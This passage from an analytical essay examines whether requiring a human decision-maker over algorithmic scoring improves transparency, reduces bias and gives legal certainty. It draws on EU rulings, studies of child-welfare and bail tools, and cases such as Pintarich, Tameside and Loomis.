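However, these experiments tested people who review or use a system's advice, not the people a decision affects. A claimant who reads "second job: +20" knows whether they have a second job and has a strong reason to look for mistakes. The same explanation could make an official less careful and still help the claimant find an error. This is a reason to send explanations directly to claimants instead of relying on officials to pass them on.

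### How adding a human can remove the right to know

Under European data protection law, a decision can become less transparent when a human takes part. Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require organisations to tell people about automated decision-making and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". These duties refer to decisions covered by Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing. The law requires the information "at least in those cases", so organisations may offer it in others, but they have no clear duty to do so when a human really decides.

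The Dutch tax authority's software automatically approved parents' applications if they had low scores, so those parents had a right to know how it worked. Parents with high scores needed an explanation most, but an official reviewed their applications, and Amnesty International concludes that this human involvement meant they did not have that right.

Wilson and colleagues think most AI systems in use probably fall outside these rights because a human is involved somewhere. They think the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the EU has since withdrawn, created a similar incentive for companies to describe their systems as having a human in the loop, because it excluded systems in which a human played a role.

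Regulators and courts disregard token human involvement, so Amnesty International overstates the problem when it says that even trivial involvement removes the right. In practice, however, a claimant needs to know how the agency made the decision to show that the official's involvement was only token, and has a right to that information only if it was. Courts could solve this problem by making the decision-maker prove that its human review was real, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber, but this would help only people who already suspect that software was involved and can afford to sue.

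Claimants still have some rights when a human decides. Anyone can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, which can include a profile or score it produced itself. The claimant in the example could learn that the score was 50, though not necessarily why. After the SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency still has these duties when a bank employee signs the decision, if the bank relies heavily on the agency's score. Under Colorado's new act, the duties to notify and explain apply whether or not a person signs the decision.

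### A direct right to an explanation

Lawmakers can also require an explanation without requiring a human decision-maker. The leading European ruling on this is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A mobile phone company refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet said that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had.

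The court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how such a system works and of the result in their own case. However complex the system is, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand either.

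The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed with different data. In the example of the two jobs, the agency would write: "With only one job on your record, your score would have been 10 and we would have granted your claim." The claimant can act on that sentence, whereas "+20" would have been misleading. But one such statement may leave out other differences that would have had the same effect, such as having no change of address on record.

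Trade secrets no longer justify refusing access outright. An organisation that wants to keep something secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The EU Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

The ruling doesn't help people whose cases a human really decided, because it interprets the same GDPR duties and so has the same limit. Article 86 of the AI Act helps some of them, because it covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final decision. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A Dutch parent whose payments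 stopped after a high score could probably have used this right to ask what role the score had played.

Article 86 covers only systems on the high-risk list, and people get an explanation only if they ask for one. An organisation might try to satisfy it with a general statement that a score "supported" the official's assessment. It is too early to know how strictly courts will read Article 86, because the act's main duties for the listed high-risk uses apply only from December 2027.

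Douglas doubts that either right can work for complex models, because post-hoc explanations are too unreliable to base an appeal on. He would allow fully automated decisions only if people can follow the model's steps. He accepts the usual objection that complex models tend to be more accurate, but thinks it matters less than it seems, because he would not automate decisions that depend on predicting how people will behave. The Dutch scorecards and Amsterdam's choice of a readable model also suggest that welfare agencies don't always need a model that nobody can follow.

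A clear explanation can still be false. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the phone company had refused her because of poor credit. The Viennese court hearing her case saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's account did not match the facts. An employee at the phone company who saw only the result could not have discovered the mismatch. The court's expert wanted the formula, the values assigned to CK, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that someone could check whether Dun & Bradstreet had applied the method it described. In October 2019 CK won a judgment ordering a proper explanation, and she was still trying to get it enforced when the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later.

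## Whether a human decision-maker reduces bias

Human review is also supposed to protect people from biased software, and Green describes the human's intended role as quality control against mistaken or biased predictions. An official may know something that the data omit, such as that a claimant missed two appointments because she had fled to a women's refuge, and can decline to sign a refusal that would be unjust. A person can also decide that past decisions were wrong, instead of repeating their prejudices as software trained on them will.

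The argument that a human decision-maker reduces bias is strongest when an injustice is visible in the case file. Often it isn't, and an official who treats every claimant conscientiously may still approve refusals that fall more heavily on one group.

### Bias in one case and bias across many

An official can recognise some bias from a single case, without statistics, if the screen shows what information the software used. For example, the software may have counted a fraud conviction against a claimant when it belongs to someone with the same name, or raised her risk score because of her nationality.

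Some bias is visible only across many cases. Amsterdam's original model, for instance, flagged blameless applicants without Dutch nationality far more often than blameless Dutch ones. An employee reviewing one of those applications might have seen no sign of bias, since the model also flagged many Dutch applicants by mistake.

Suppose the software at another welfare agency wrongly refuses 10% of eligible claimants in one group and 15% in another. An official who has dealt with 40 eligible claimants from each group would have seen, on average, four wrongful refusals in the first group and six in the second. But these numbers vary by chance, and about 30% of the time the first group would have at least as many wrongful refusals as the second.

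Researchers who want to detect a difference usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. They also accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of eligible claimants needed in each group is then roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. The middle term measures how much the refusals vary by chance. The last term is the square of the gap, so smaller gaps are much harder to find. If the rates were 10% and 12.5%, the agency would need about 2,500 people in each group.

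One official rarely has this much evidence. An official who spends 15 minutes on each claim handles 640 claims a month. If one claimant in ten belongs to the smaller group, the official will need more than ten months to see 680 of its members, even if all of them are eligible. The official would also have to know each claimant's group and whether each refusal was right, including the refusals that nobody appealed.

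An official can still narrow a gap without knowing that it exists. If the official catches 40% of the wrongful refusals in both groups, the rates fall from 10% and 15% to 6% and 9%, and the gap shrinks from five points to three. But if the official finds explanations from the group with the lower rate easier to believe, and catches half of its wrongful refusals but only 30% of the other group's, the rates fall to 5% and 10.5%. Both groups are better off, but the gap grows to 5.5 points. The effect of review on bias therefore depends on the share of each group's wrongful refusals that the official catches.

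### Experiments on hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals resist discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants did as many sums as they could in five minutes. They also received money to invest and chose how much of the proceeds to return to the lender. The researchers then trained software to predict from personal details who would do well at each task.

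They built a "generic" version that used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version that used neither. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from the generic version and a third from the fair one. Their pay depended partly on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. People using the generic version got a clearer warning than most officials get. The researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how it had graded each trait, including gender.

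The professionals were as likely to follow the generic version as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair version and became a preference for men with the generic version. The generic version also biased their choices against Italian applicants. The fair version did not reduce bias based on nationality.

Even when the software graded one applicant two points higher overall, these people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the software's modest influence was enough to change which sex they favoured. A high rate of overrides therefore doesn't show that an agency's reviewers are filtering out discrimination.

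The professionals' choices also reflected their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant, which the researchers had asked about at the start. These preferences had about the same effect whether the professionals had the fair version, the generic version or no software. Some overrides of the fair version therefore reintroduced discrimination.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants said that they saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The Commission proposed the AI Act's oversight rules, but its own EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

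The experiment left out much of what supporters value in a human reviewer. Participants saw six traits for each applicant and could not telephone anyone, read a full CV or ask about a gap in it. The experiment shows that a warning and good intentions don't reliably stop people from absorbing biased advice, but not what they would do with better information.

A 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, *No Thoughts Just AI*, found a stronger effect. In it, 528 people screened résumés with the help of simulated language models biased towards candidates of particular races. According to *BiasLab* (2026), participants without AI chose candidates from different groups at equal rates, while those with a biased model chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) adds that this happened even when the model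 was only moderately biased.

Recruiters can be biased without software, though they may take more care when they know that researchers are watching than they do at work. In a 2004 field experiment, which *Linguistic Triggers* also describes, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés that were identical except for the names. Those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

People's responses to a score can also introduce bias. In Ben Green and Yiling Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019), people recruited online predicted how likely defendants were to break the conditions of their pretrial release. Seeing a risk score led participants to raise their predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. The participants were not judges, but studies of real courts soon found related problems.

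### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

In Kentucky, judges receive a risk score and a recommendation before deciding whether someone must pay bail to leave jail before trial. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) examines how judges used this tool. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in Albright's study, the racial gap was wider with the tool than before it, and wider than it would have been if every judge had followed the recommendations.

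*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) traces the gap to two sources. Among defendants the tool had rated low or moderate risk, judges overrode it more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more closely.

The county effect can produce a gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. For example, two counties might each have 1,000 defendants whom the tool recommends for release. In the first, 800 are white and 200 are Black, and judges follow the recommendation 90% of the time. In the second, there are 500 of each, and judges follow it 60% of the time. Across the two counties, 78.5% of the white defendants are released, compared with 68.6% of the Black defendants. No judge could see this gap in their own cases, because it arises from the difference between courts.

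Virginia gave judges a score intended to identify people convicted of non-violent felonies who could safely avoid prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that racial disparities grew in the courts that appeared to use the score most. They also found that judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores.

This leniency created a difference between age groups that the score alone would not have produced, but many people would defend it. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they regard young people as less to blame. A reviewer who departs from the software may therefore add a disparity for a good moral reason, a bad one, or none that the reviewer could state. People have to judge whether the disparity is justified, since statistics can only measure it.

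### Child welfare workers in Allegheny County

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of items from county records into a score from 1 to 20. The first version estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years, and the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care. Staff saw the highest score for any child in the family. If the foster care score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

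For about the first year and a half, a fault corrupted some of the scores. Certain database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool might treat a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues could later recalculate the correct scores, which gave them a rare chance to see how professionals deal with faulty software in real cases. They examined 11,802 reports for which the tool displayed a score and staff made the decision.

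The workers used more than the displayed score to decide which reports to investigate. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and only about 30% of the rest. Had they relied on the displayed score alone, the two rates would have been the same. Investigators who visited the families then opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, so the workers had evidently found real signs of trouble that the displayed score did not reflect.

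Workers were less successful when the score was too high, except at the top of the scale. Of all the reports labelled mandatory, they sent 66% for investigation. They also sent 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so most of these families still faced an investigation. Many of the faulty scores were less dangerous than the word "fault" suggests, because they were close to the correct ones.

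De-Arteaga and colleagues also concluded that the tool had neither significantly reduced nor significantly increased the racial disparity in investigations. After the county introduced it, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. The study therefore gives firm evidence that human decision-makers corrected faulty scores, but not that the racial gap narrowed.

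Cheng and colleagues compared the racial gap in the workers' actual decisions with the gap under an imaginary system that would investigate every family with a score of 15 or more. Their *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) updates the figures using better data that the county supplied later, partly because the original file had sometimes given one child several identity numbers. In the corrected data, the imaginary system would have investigated 67.9% of the Black children and 50.0% of the white children, a gap of 17.9 points. The workers, who could see the scores, investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

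The cut-off does not seem to explain the difference, even though the imaginary system would have investigated many more families than the workers did. The tool's foster care score alone marked far fewer families for mandatory investigation than the workers investigated, but it still marked 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. In the original data, Cheng and colleagues found that the workers' gap was smaller than the system's at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

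A narrower gap isn't necessarily fairer. If children in one group face more danger, investigating both groups at the same rate would leave some of those children unprotected. An investigation can also bring a family both useful help and distress. The researchers therefore checked whether decisions matched what later happened to the children. The difference in accuracy between Black and white children was 13.6 points for the tool alone and 5.8 points for the workers with the tool, which suggests that the workers were not simply ignoring risk.

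Accuracy is hard to measure here, however, because a child whom nobody investigates is less likely to enter foster care, whatever the danger at home. Overall, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the original data but two points less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the figures show which was better.

### How the workers narrowed the gap

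Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021 to find out how the workers did it. Nearly all the explanations concerned information the tool lacked. It did not properly account for the allegation that had prompted the call. In one report the researchers observed, the tool gave the maximum score of 20 because of the family's long history with public services. But the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in an investigation. In another, the tool gave a family a middling score of 11. The caseworker recommended an investigation because of the combination of alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and dental problems.

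Most of these judgments were not directly about race. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), GroupLens' shorter account of the research, describes a worker who dismissed a parent's prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the present report. Caseworkers thought that the tool gave high scores to people who relied on public services and low scores to people who paid for private ones, because only the public services left records with the county. Black families in the area had more contact with public services, so correcting for the missing context also tended to reduce the racial gap. One supervisor told the researchers that a smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome".

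Five caseworkers said they considered whether racial prejudice had affected who got reported. One reviewed the case of a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals and seven fillings, and believed that his dentist had failed to report the neglect because the boy was white. A tool that learns from the reports can't supply this kind of knowledge about how the data was produced.

The interviews took place three years after the period the figures cover, and the county had introduced a new version of the tool by then. The interviews offer plausible explanations for the smaller gap but can't prove which of them produced it.

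Still, the Allegheny workers had advantages over the reviewers in the other studies. They heard the allegation and could open the records the tool had used, so they could find a family's history even when the tool wrongly reported none. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw only the traits that the software had already graded.

The order of work also helped. Caseworkers gathered the facts, assessed the danger and made a recommendation before running the tool, so they had their own judgment to compare with the score. A supervisor then read the whole report and made the decision. Staff often discussed difficult cases with colleagues.

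Experience may have been just as important. The workers in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a later study of hotline workers, found that less experienced staff made decisions closer to the scores than senior workers who had done the job without them. If new staff learn the job with the scores, the county could lose this safeguard as its experienced workers leave, even if the rules stay the same.

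The workers made sensible decisions about families whose scores were wrong, but this did not fix the fault, and the tool went on producing wrong scores for other families. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score. They also warn that staff might then have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

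### A randomised trial in Colorado

Allegheny County introduced its tool everywhere at once, so other changes might explain what happened afterwards. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) avoids that problem with a randomised trial of 4,681 children reported to a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each family and decided whether to investigate. For a randomly chosen half of the families, the teams could also see a risk score from a tool similar to Allegheny's.

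When teams could not see the score, they were 20 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. Much of the difference came from children who would have scored low. With the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. Here the software seems to have corrected a human bias, perhaps by prompting the teams to compare these children with others at similar risk.

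Grimon and Mills urge caution about the result. The sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups they compared contained only a couple of dozen. They detected no increase in harm from the change among low-scoring Black children, but with so few children they could have missed an increase.

Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with child abuse or neglect into an index of harm. Across the whole trial, the index was lower for families whose scores the teams could see. Admissions involving injuries were 21% lower, although that difference alone was not quite statistically significant at the usual level. The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or concentrating on those with high scores. Their notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often when they had the score. The score may have saved them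 the work of piecing together a family's history, so that they could think about what had changed.

The law did not allow the researchers to let the tool decide alone, so they simulated it. They ranked the families whose scores nobody had seen by score and assumed the county would investigate the top 30%, the same share as in reality. Under that rule, the county would have investigated significantly more Hispanic children and children from low-income families than social workers chose without the score. Teams with the score came closer to equal treatment by race, ethnicity, sex and income than the tool alone, though some of these estimates are imprecise.

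The Colorado workers shared many of the Allegheny workers' advantages. They knew the tool summarised past records and could not take account of the new allegation. Their managers had trained them with examples in which the score was a poor guide, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse involving a child with no history. The team heard the full report before anyone looked up the score and had to reach a unanimous decision.

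### Compared with what?

A claim that human review reduces bias needs a comparison to support it. The table shows what each study found for people alone, software alone and the two together.

| Setting | People alone | Software alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County: gap between Black and white children's investigation rates | 7.8 points | 17.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Colorado: gap between Black children's investigation rate and other children's | 20 points | Larger than for people with software | Smallest of the three |
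| Kentucky: racial gap in bail | Smaller than for people with software | Smaller than for people with software | Largest of the three |
| Hiring and lending experiment, generic version | Favoured women | Strongly favoured men | Favoured men |
| Résumé experiment | Equal rates by race | Favoured candidates of particular races | Chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time |

How much human review appears to reduce bias can depend on what it is compared with. In Allegheny County, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 10.8 points smaller when workers used the tool than it would have been if the tool had decided alone. But the gap was almost the same as before the tool arrived, when workers investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a difference of 7.8 points. As in Dane County, the people mainly prevented the software from making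 things worse.

The smaller racial gap under human review is a good reason to keep workers involved if the realistic alternative is to let the software decide. It is a weaker reason to buy the software, because the agency could have achieved nearly the same gap without it. Colorado had a better reason, since workers using the tool appeared to do better than either the workers or the tool alone. In Kentucky, judges using the tool produced a wider racial gap than either alone, so a law requiring judges to keep the final say would have protected the arrangement with the widest gap.

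None of the field studies compared human review with software that someone had tested and corrected for group differences. The closest example is the Joint Research Centre's experiment, in which a fair version of the software left out gender and nationality. This version removed the gender bias that people showed on their own, whereas human oversight did not remove the generic version's bias. Leaving out the two traits reduced the software's accuracy from more than 91% to 84.5%. It also doesn't guarantee equal results, because the fair version still used information such as income, which may differ between men and women.

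An agency can test for bias even though a single official can't. To detect a difference between wrongful refusal rates of 10% and 15%, staff would have to determine the correct decision for about 1,360 eligible claimants. At 15 minutes each, that takes 340 hours, or about a month's work for two officials, plus the time spent on claimants who turn out to be ineligible.

Suppose the test shows that the software counts gaps in employment against claimants, and that the second group has more such gaps because more of its members care for relatives. Dropping that rule might lower the second group's rate from 15% to 10%, the same as the first group's. Everyone in the second group would benefit, including people whose claims no official examines closely. An official who caught 40% of wrongful refusals in both groups would instead lower the rates to 6% and 9%. Review alone would therefore leave fewer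 errors than correcting the software alone, but the rates would remain unequal. Doing both could lower both rates to 6%, if the official still caught 40% of wrongful refusals.

A test of the software is only as good as the outcomes used to check its predictions. In Allegheny County, the tool predicted new reports and foster care placements, which both depend on decisions by neighbours, teachers, dentists and the agency itself. If people report Black families too readily, a tool that predicts those reports accurately will pass an accuracy test and still reproduce the bias. The caseworkers who suspected prejudice in the reports knew about this problem. Their knowledge could help an agency choose what to predict and what to test, which would affect every family instead of only those whose files reach a perceptive caseworker.

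## Whether a human decision-maker gives legal security

A claimant who receives a letter from an agency needs to know whether it is a binding decision, who is responsible if it is wrong, and how to get it overturned. Claimants who are granted a benefit need to know this too, since they may sign a lease relying on the letter. Supporters of human-in-the-loop requirements expect an official's signature to settle these questions. Judges and legislatures developed administrative law for people who hold an office, weigh the facts and can explain their decisions afterwards, so a decision by such a person fits the existing rules.

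### Whether a decision needs a human mind

A statute usually gives a power to an office, such as a tax commissioner or a minister, because the legislature wants the person in that position to use judgment. On this view, an agency can't pass the power to a program that the statute doesn't mention. A human decision-maker also fixes when the agency used its power. An agency can often use a power only once in each case, and after that both sides can rely on the result.

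An Australian case shows how this reasoning can go wrong for the person who relies on it. In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The official handling the request spoke to Pintarich, typed some details into a template for bulk letters and had the result sent without reading it. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and called this a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In May 2015 the tax office told him he owed another A$344,604.90.

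According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), Pintarich argued that the tax office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not use it again. Two of the three judges ruled against him in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). They agreed that he had read the letter in the natural way, but held that a decision to cancel interest needs "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. The official had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so much. So there was no decision, and the tax office could still make a less generous one. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018). The institute's commentator thought the debate about what counts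 as a decision was of no practical help in running a modern tax system.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought it would undermine administrative law if an agency could use what its official had been thinking to disown a letter that looks like a decision. He also pointed out that the bank had relied on the letter. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable, but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted they would be rare, since agencies increasingly mix automated and human work.

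The case involved a letter template and one particular power, so it doesn't make every automated decision in Australia void. But its reasoning weakens the argument that a human decision-maker brings legal certainty. A claimant who receives a letter can't tell what the official was thinking, and the agency controls most of the evidence about it. If an official signs a batch of grants without reading them, the agency could later argue that it never decided those claims, even after the claimants have spent the money on rent. The same rule could protect people, for example if a template produced a demand for money that no official had intended.

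### Authorising the software by statute

A legislature can avoid the problem by stating in law that a program may make decisions. Kerr gave the example of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a computer program's decisions count as the agency's own. Anyone can look up whether such a clause exists, without finding out what an official thought.

Germany has a general rule on full automation in section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. An agency may fully automate a decision only if a specific law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a *Beurteilungsspielraum*, a margin within which the agency makes its own assessment. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, explain that the legislature wanted to make clear that a decision made without a human is legally a decision, and to keep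 for itself the choice of where agencies may use one. German law already treated traffic light signals as official orders, and it treats some permits as granted when an agency misses a deadline, though some German lawyers had doubted that an official decision could exist without anybody's intention behind it.

Few agencies have used section 35a. The main examples are vehicle registration and the fee that German households pay for public broadcasting. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* provides the necessary permission for the fee, again only where there is no discretion.

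Welfare and tax have their own, looser rules. A German welfare agency may fully automate a decision as long as nothing about the individual case calls for an official. Tax officials review returns that software flags as unusual, a random sample, and returns on which the taxpayer has asked for a person in a special section of the form. Agencies in general must also consider relevant facts that a claimant supplies and the automatic procedure would miss. Officials can then concentrate on the cases where they are likely to have knowledge that the software lacks.

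In Germany, an agency that automates a decision without permission acts unlawfully, but according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer the decision is usually not void. A court may also treat the breach as irrelevant. If the decision required discretion, the fault is more serious and the decision may be void. The rule therefore gives more certainty to the agency than to a claimant, who may lose even after proving that no human made the decision.

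The line at discretion is also hard to draw. A law may leave an agency no discretion but make the outcome depend on the "prevailing public interest", which no simple program can determine. An agency may also formally have discretion in a case where only one answer would be lawful. Bavaria dropped the restriction in 2022 and instead requires its agencies to check their decision-making algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and to give people an easy way to reach a human for advice or a hearing.

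Italy took a different route because its legislation left a gap. No Italian rule defines an automated decision, and the general law on administrative procedure merely directs public bodies to use automated tools to work more efficiently (Galetta and D'Ancona, *Italy*, 2026). Galetta and Pinotti (2023) argue that this provision covers steps within a procedure but not the final decision.

The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, considered this question in 2019 in disputes over a national hiring programme for teachers. An algorithm had sent some teachers far from home while colleagues with lower scores got the places they wanted. In April the court treated the algorithm as a legal rule in mathematical form, so teachers were entitled to know the rule and judges to review it in full. The court also said that the rule must settle every case in advance, because a computer has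 no discretion. In December it accepted the use of algorithms in discretionary decisions, but required a person who could check, confirm or reject the result. The teachers' main complaint was that nobody could tell them why the places had gone to others, rather than that no human had decided. Iorio (2026) likewise treats transparency as an essential safeguard of the legitimacy of digital decisions.

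English law has neither a general statute like Germany's nor a ruling like Italy's. According to Mondaq's *AI and public law*, the Law Commission, which recommends reforms in England and Wales, acknowledges that nobody has settled whether an agency may lawfully use automation to perform a particular statutory function. The Commission regards building a coherent legal framework as arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law".

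### What an official should know before signing

Supporters also expect a human decision to be easier to challenge. Judges have long examined what an official considered and left out, and whether the conclusion follows. A 1976 English precedent concerns officials who decide without knowing enough.

The newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, had cancelled a plan to abolish its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The Education Secretary ordered the council to carry out the plan because he doubted it could select pupils in time when teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without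 them.

Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, applies this duty to officials who use AI. (He is not the Huq who opposes a general right to a human decision.) The UK's statutory safeguards for automated decisions do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved, but the agency is still legally responsible for the decision. He argues that an agency that relies heavily on a recommendation may need to know whether the system is reliable and suited to the task in order to decide rationally. In that case, it must inquire into the system as well as the claimant's circumstances. How far it must go depends on the statute and on how much the official relies on the software.

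The welfare official who has 58 seconds per claim could not make such inquiries, but the agency could make them once for all 10,000 claims. It could test the software on past claims and tell its officials where it tends to fail. A claimant could then challenge a refusal on the ground that the agency had never done this, without proving that the official was inattentive. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns local authorities that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are.

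However, the duty is not demanding. In a case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court said that the public body mainly decides how far to inquire, and that judges will step in only if no reasonable body could have thought it knew enough. The administrative law scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Samiul Huq thinks it can adapt, because the information a rational official needs depends on the circumstances. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, sees signs of a stricter duty in some decisions to detain migrants, so judges may expect more when someone's liberty is at stake. A claimant must also normally go to court within three months, which leaves little time to learn how a program works.

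English judges have demanded this kind of inquiry under another duty. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached their duty to consider equality by never trying to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The police replied that an officer checked every match. The judges did not accept this as a substitute for investigating the software, and noted that people also make mistakes when they identify faces. Nor did they accept the manufacturer's wish to keep its training data secret as an excuse. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* considers both duties as routes for challenging public bodies that decide without collecting the data they need.

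The Wisconsin Supreme Court required less in *State v. Loomis*. It let judges see COMPAS scores before sentencing if the report included warnings that the developer keeps the weighting of factors secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some researchers have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. The report also had to disclose that nobody had checked the tool against Wisconsin's population and that its designers had not built it for sentencing. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score.

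A judge learns from the warnings that important facts are missing, but the warnings don't require anyone to find them. The reasons independent of the score also make a sentence harder to appeal, because once a judge has cited the seriousness of the crime, a defendant can hardly prove that a wrong score affected how serious the judge thought it was.

Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the Wisconsin warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They asked 878 Americans with jury experience to make bail decisions in 50 past cases, knowing which defendants had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence but not their decisions, and did not help them identify who would reoffend. Plainer wording and information about the machine's low accuracy made essentially no difference.

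Participants in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment followed the advice significantly less only when they received strong graphical warnings together with feedback and payment for correct answers. They then tended to reject the advice when it was closer to the truth. The participants were laypeople deciding on bail, and trained judges passing sentence might respond differently. But the experiment offers no evidence that warnings work, which a court needs if it relies on them to preserve a judge's independence.

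### Who takes the blame

If a person signs each decision, there is somebody to question, discipline or sue. Supporters worry that otherwise nobody could be held responsible for a harmful result to which programmers, managers and suppliers each contributed. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

The person held responsible for an automated decision may have had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

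Chiodo and colleagues describe how one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Uber expected its driver to sit with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, ready to take over. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it crashed. Its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber had not programmed the system to recognise people crossing outside a marked crossing, so it classed her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". The system warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

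Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. They found no basis for charging Uber, which settled with the victim's family. The driver's inattention was serious, but Uber had designed a job that consisted of long stretches of watching, which people do badly.

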